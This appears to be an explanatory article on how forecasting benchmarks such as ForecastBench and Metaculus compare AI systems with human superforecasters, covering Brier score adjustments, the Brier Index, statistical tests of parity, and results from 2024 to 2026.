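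Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For these, the adjustment subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. A forecaster who scores 0.17 where the market scored 0.20 gets −0.03, and one who scores 0.06 where the market scored 0.05 gets +0.01. Lower is better, so the first forecaster did better after the adjustment despite having the worse raw score.

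The other half come from databases of prices, conflicts and records, and often have no market price. For these, the method treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's ability and a question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the scores together. Suppose a superforecaster scores 0.10 on questions where an older model scores 0.12, and a newer model scores 0.13 on questions where the older one scores 0.15. Both beat the older model by 0.02, so the method rates them as equal even though they answered different questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the method extrapolates the comparison between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters entirely through such intermediate models, and each of these models adds uncertainty.

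In the institute's simulations, the adjusted score's ranking correlated 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for a peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The adjustment assumes that a harder question raises everyone's Brier score by the same amount. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested this on 423,396 forecasts of market questions and found that when the market's Brier score rises by 0.1, the average forecaster's rises by only 0.067. The adjustment therefore makes forecasters look better on questions that are hard for the market. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changes their adjusted score only slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

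ForecastBench reports results as a Brier Index, (1 − √B) × 100, where B is the average Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced the index. Always forecasting 50% gives 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. On a single question the index is a form of absolute error, so it is not proper. After a reader raised this, the institute agreed that the transformation is nonlinear but explained that it doesn't change the ranking, because it is applied only to the final average.

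The index can mislead anyone who follows it over time, because it can change even when the forecasts don't. To convert adjusted scores to the index, ForecastBench first adds the average difficulty of all the market questions. The superforecasters' adjusted market score has stayed at −0.0173 since 2024. In April 2026 the average difficulty was about 0.056, which gave them an index of 80.3. By August harder questions had raised the average to 0.077, which lowered their index to 75.6.

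#### Where people and AI systems stand

In October 2025 the superforecasters led ForecastBench with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5, and Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute later moved the projection to March 2027, and then to May 2027 because it had changed the scale from Brier scores to the Brier Index. In July 2026, before any of these dates, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

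The evidence that AI matches superforecasters is weaker than the evidence that AI has improved. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41. A small p-value would have been evidence against equal accuracy, but a large one can also mean that there are too few questions to tell. On market questions, Cassi's adjusted score in August was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173. Judging from Dominus's confidence intervals, this difference is less than half its standard error, and confirming it would take almost 30 times as many questions on each side.

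Dominus also asked whether forecasters improve on the market price, which ForecastBench shows to both people and AI systems before they answer, so that the price is in effect their prior. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price in a test without the correction. Dominus considers the uncorrected results fair for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis.

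A forecaster who copied the displayed price would have an index of 70.93, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. ForecastBench's own baseline models score about 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Most of their apparent skill comes from the price, and they would score higher by just copying it.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the claim of parity compares AI systems that keep improving with people's forecasts from 2024. In the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters added that with enough AI systems in the test, one would eventually pass them by chance. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but both objections are sound. The institute itself lists the old human forecasts among its caveats.

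Metaculus avoids both problems by having people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time, and by using separate questions to select the bots. The newest results are in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December.

| Season | Bots' head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' typical probability for the outcome, compared with professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
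| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 0.3% lower |

The bots closed almost the whole gap within a year. The last interval follows from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, twelve times the 0.26-point gap. Confirming a lead that small would take roughly 600 times as many questions. The summer result therefore rules out a gap like the one in 2025, but either side could still have a modest lead.

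Individually, the professionals are still slightly ahead of the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

People and AI are also close together in other contests. On 20 August, a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, and AI agents held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Like the individual rankings, these standings depend partly on luck. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judged that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

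The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. People and current AI systems would then forecast the same questions for the first time since 2024, although Good Judgment warns that a single round would soon be out of date again.
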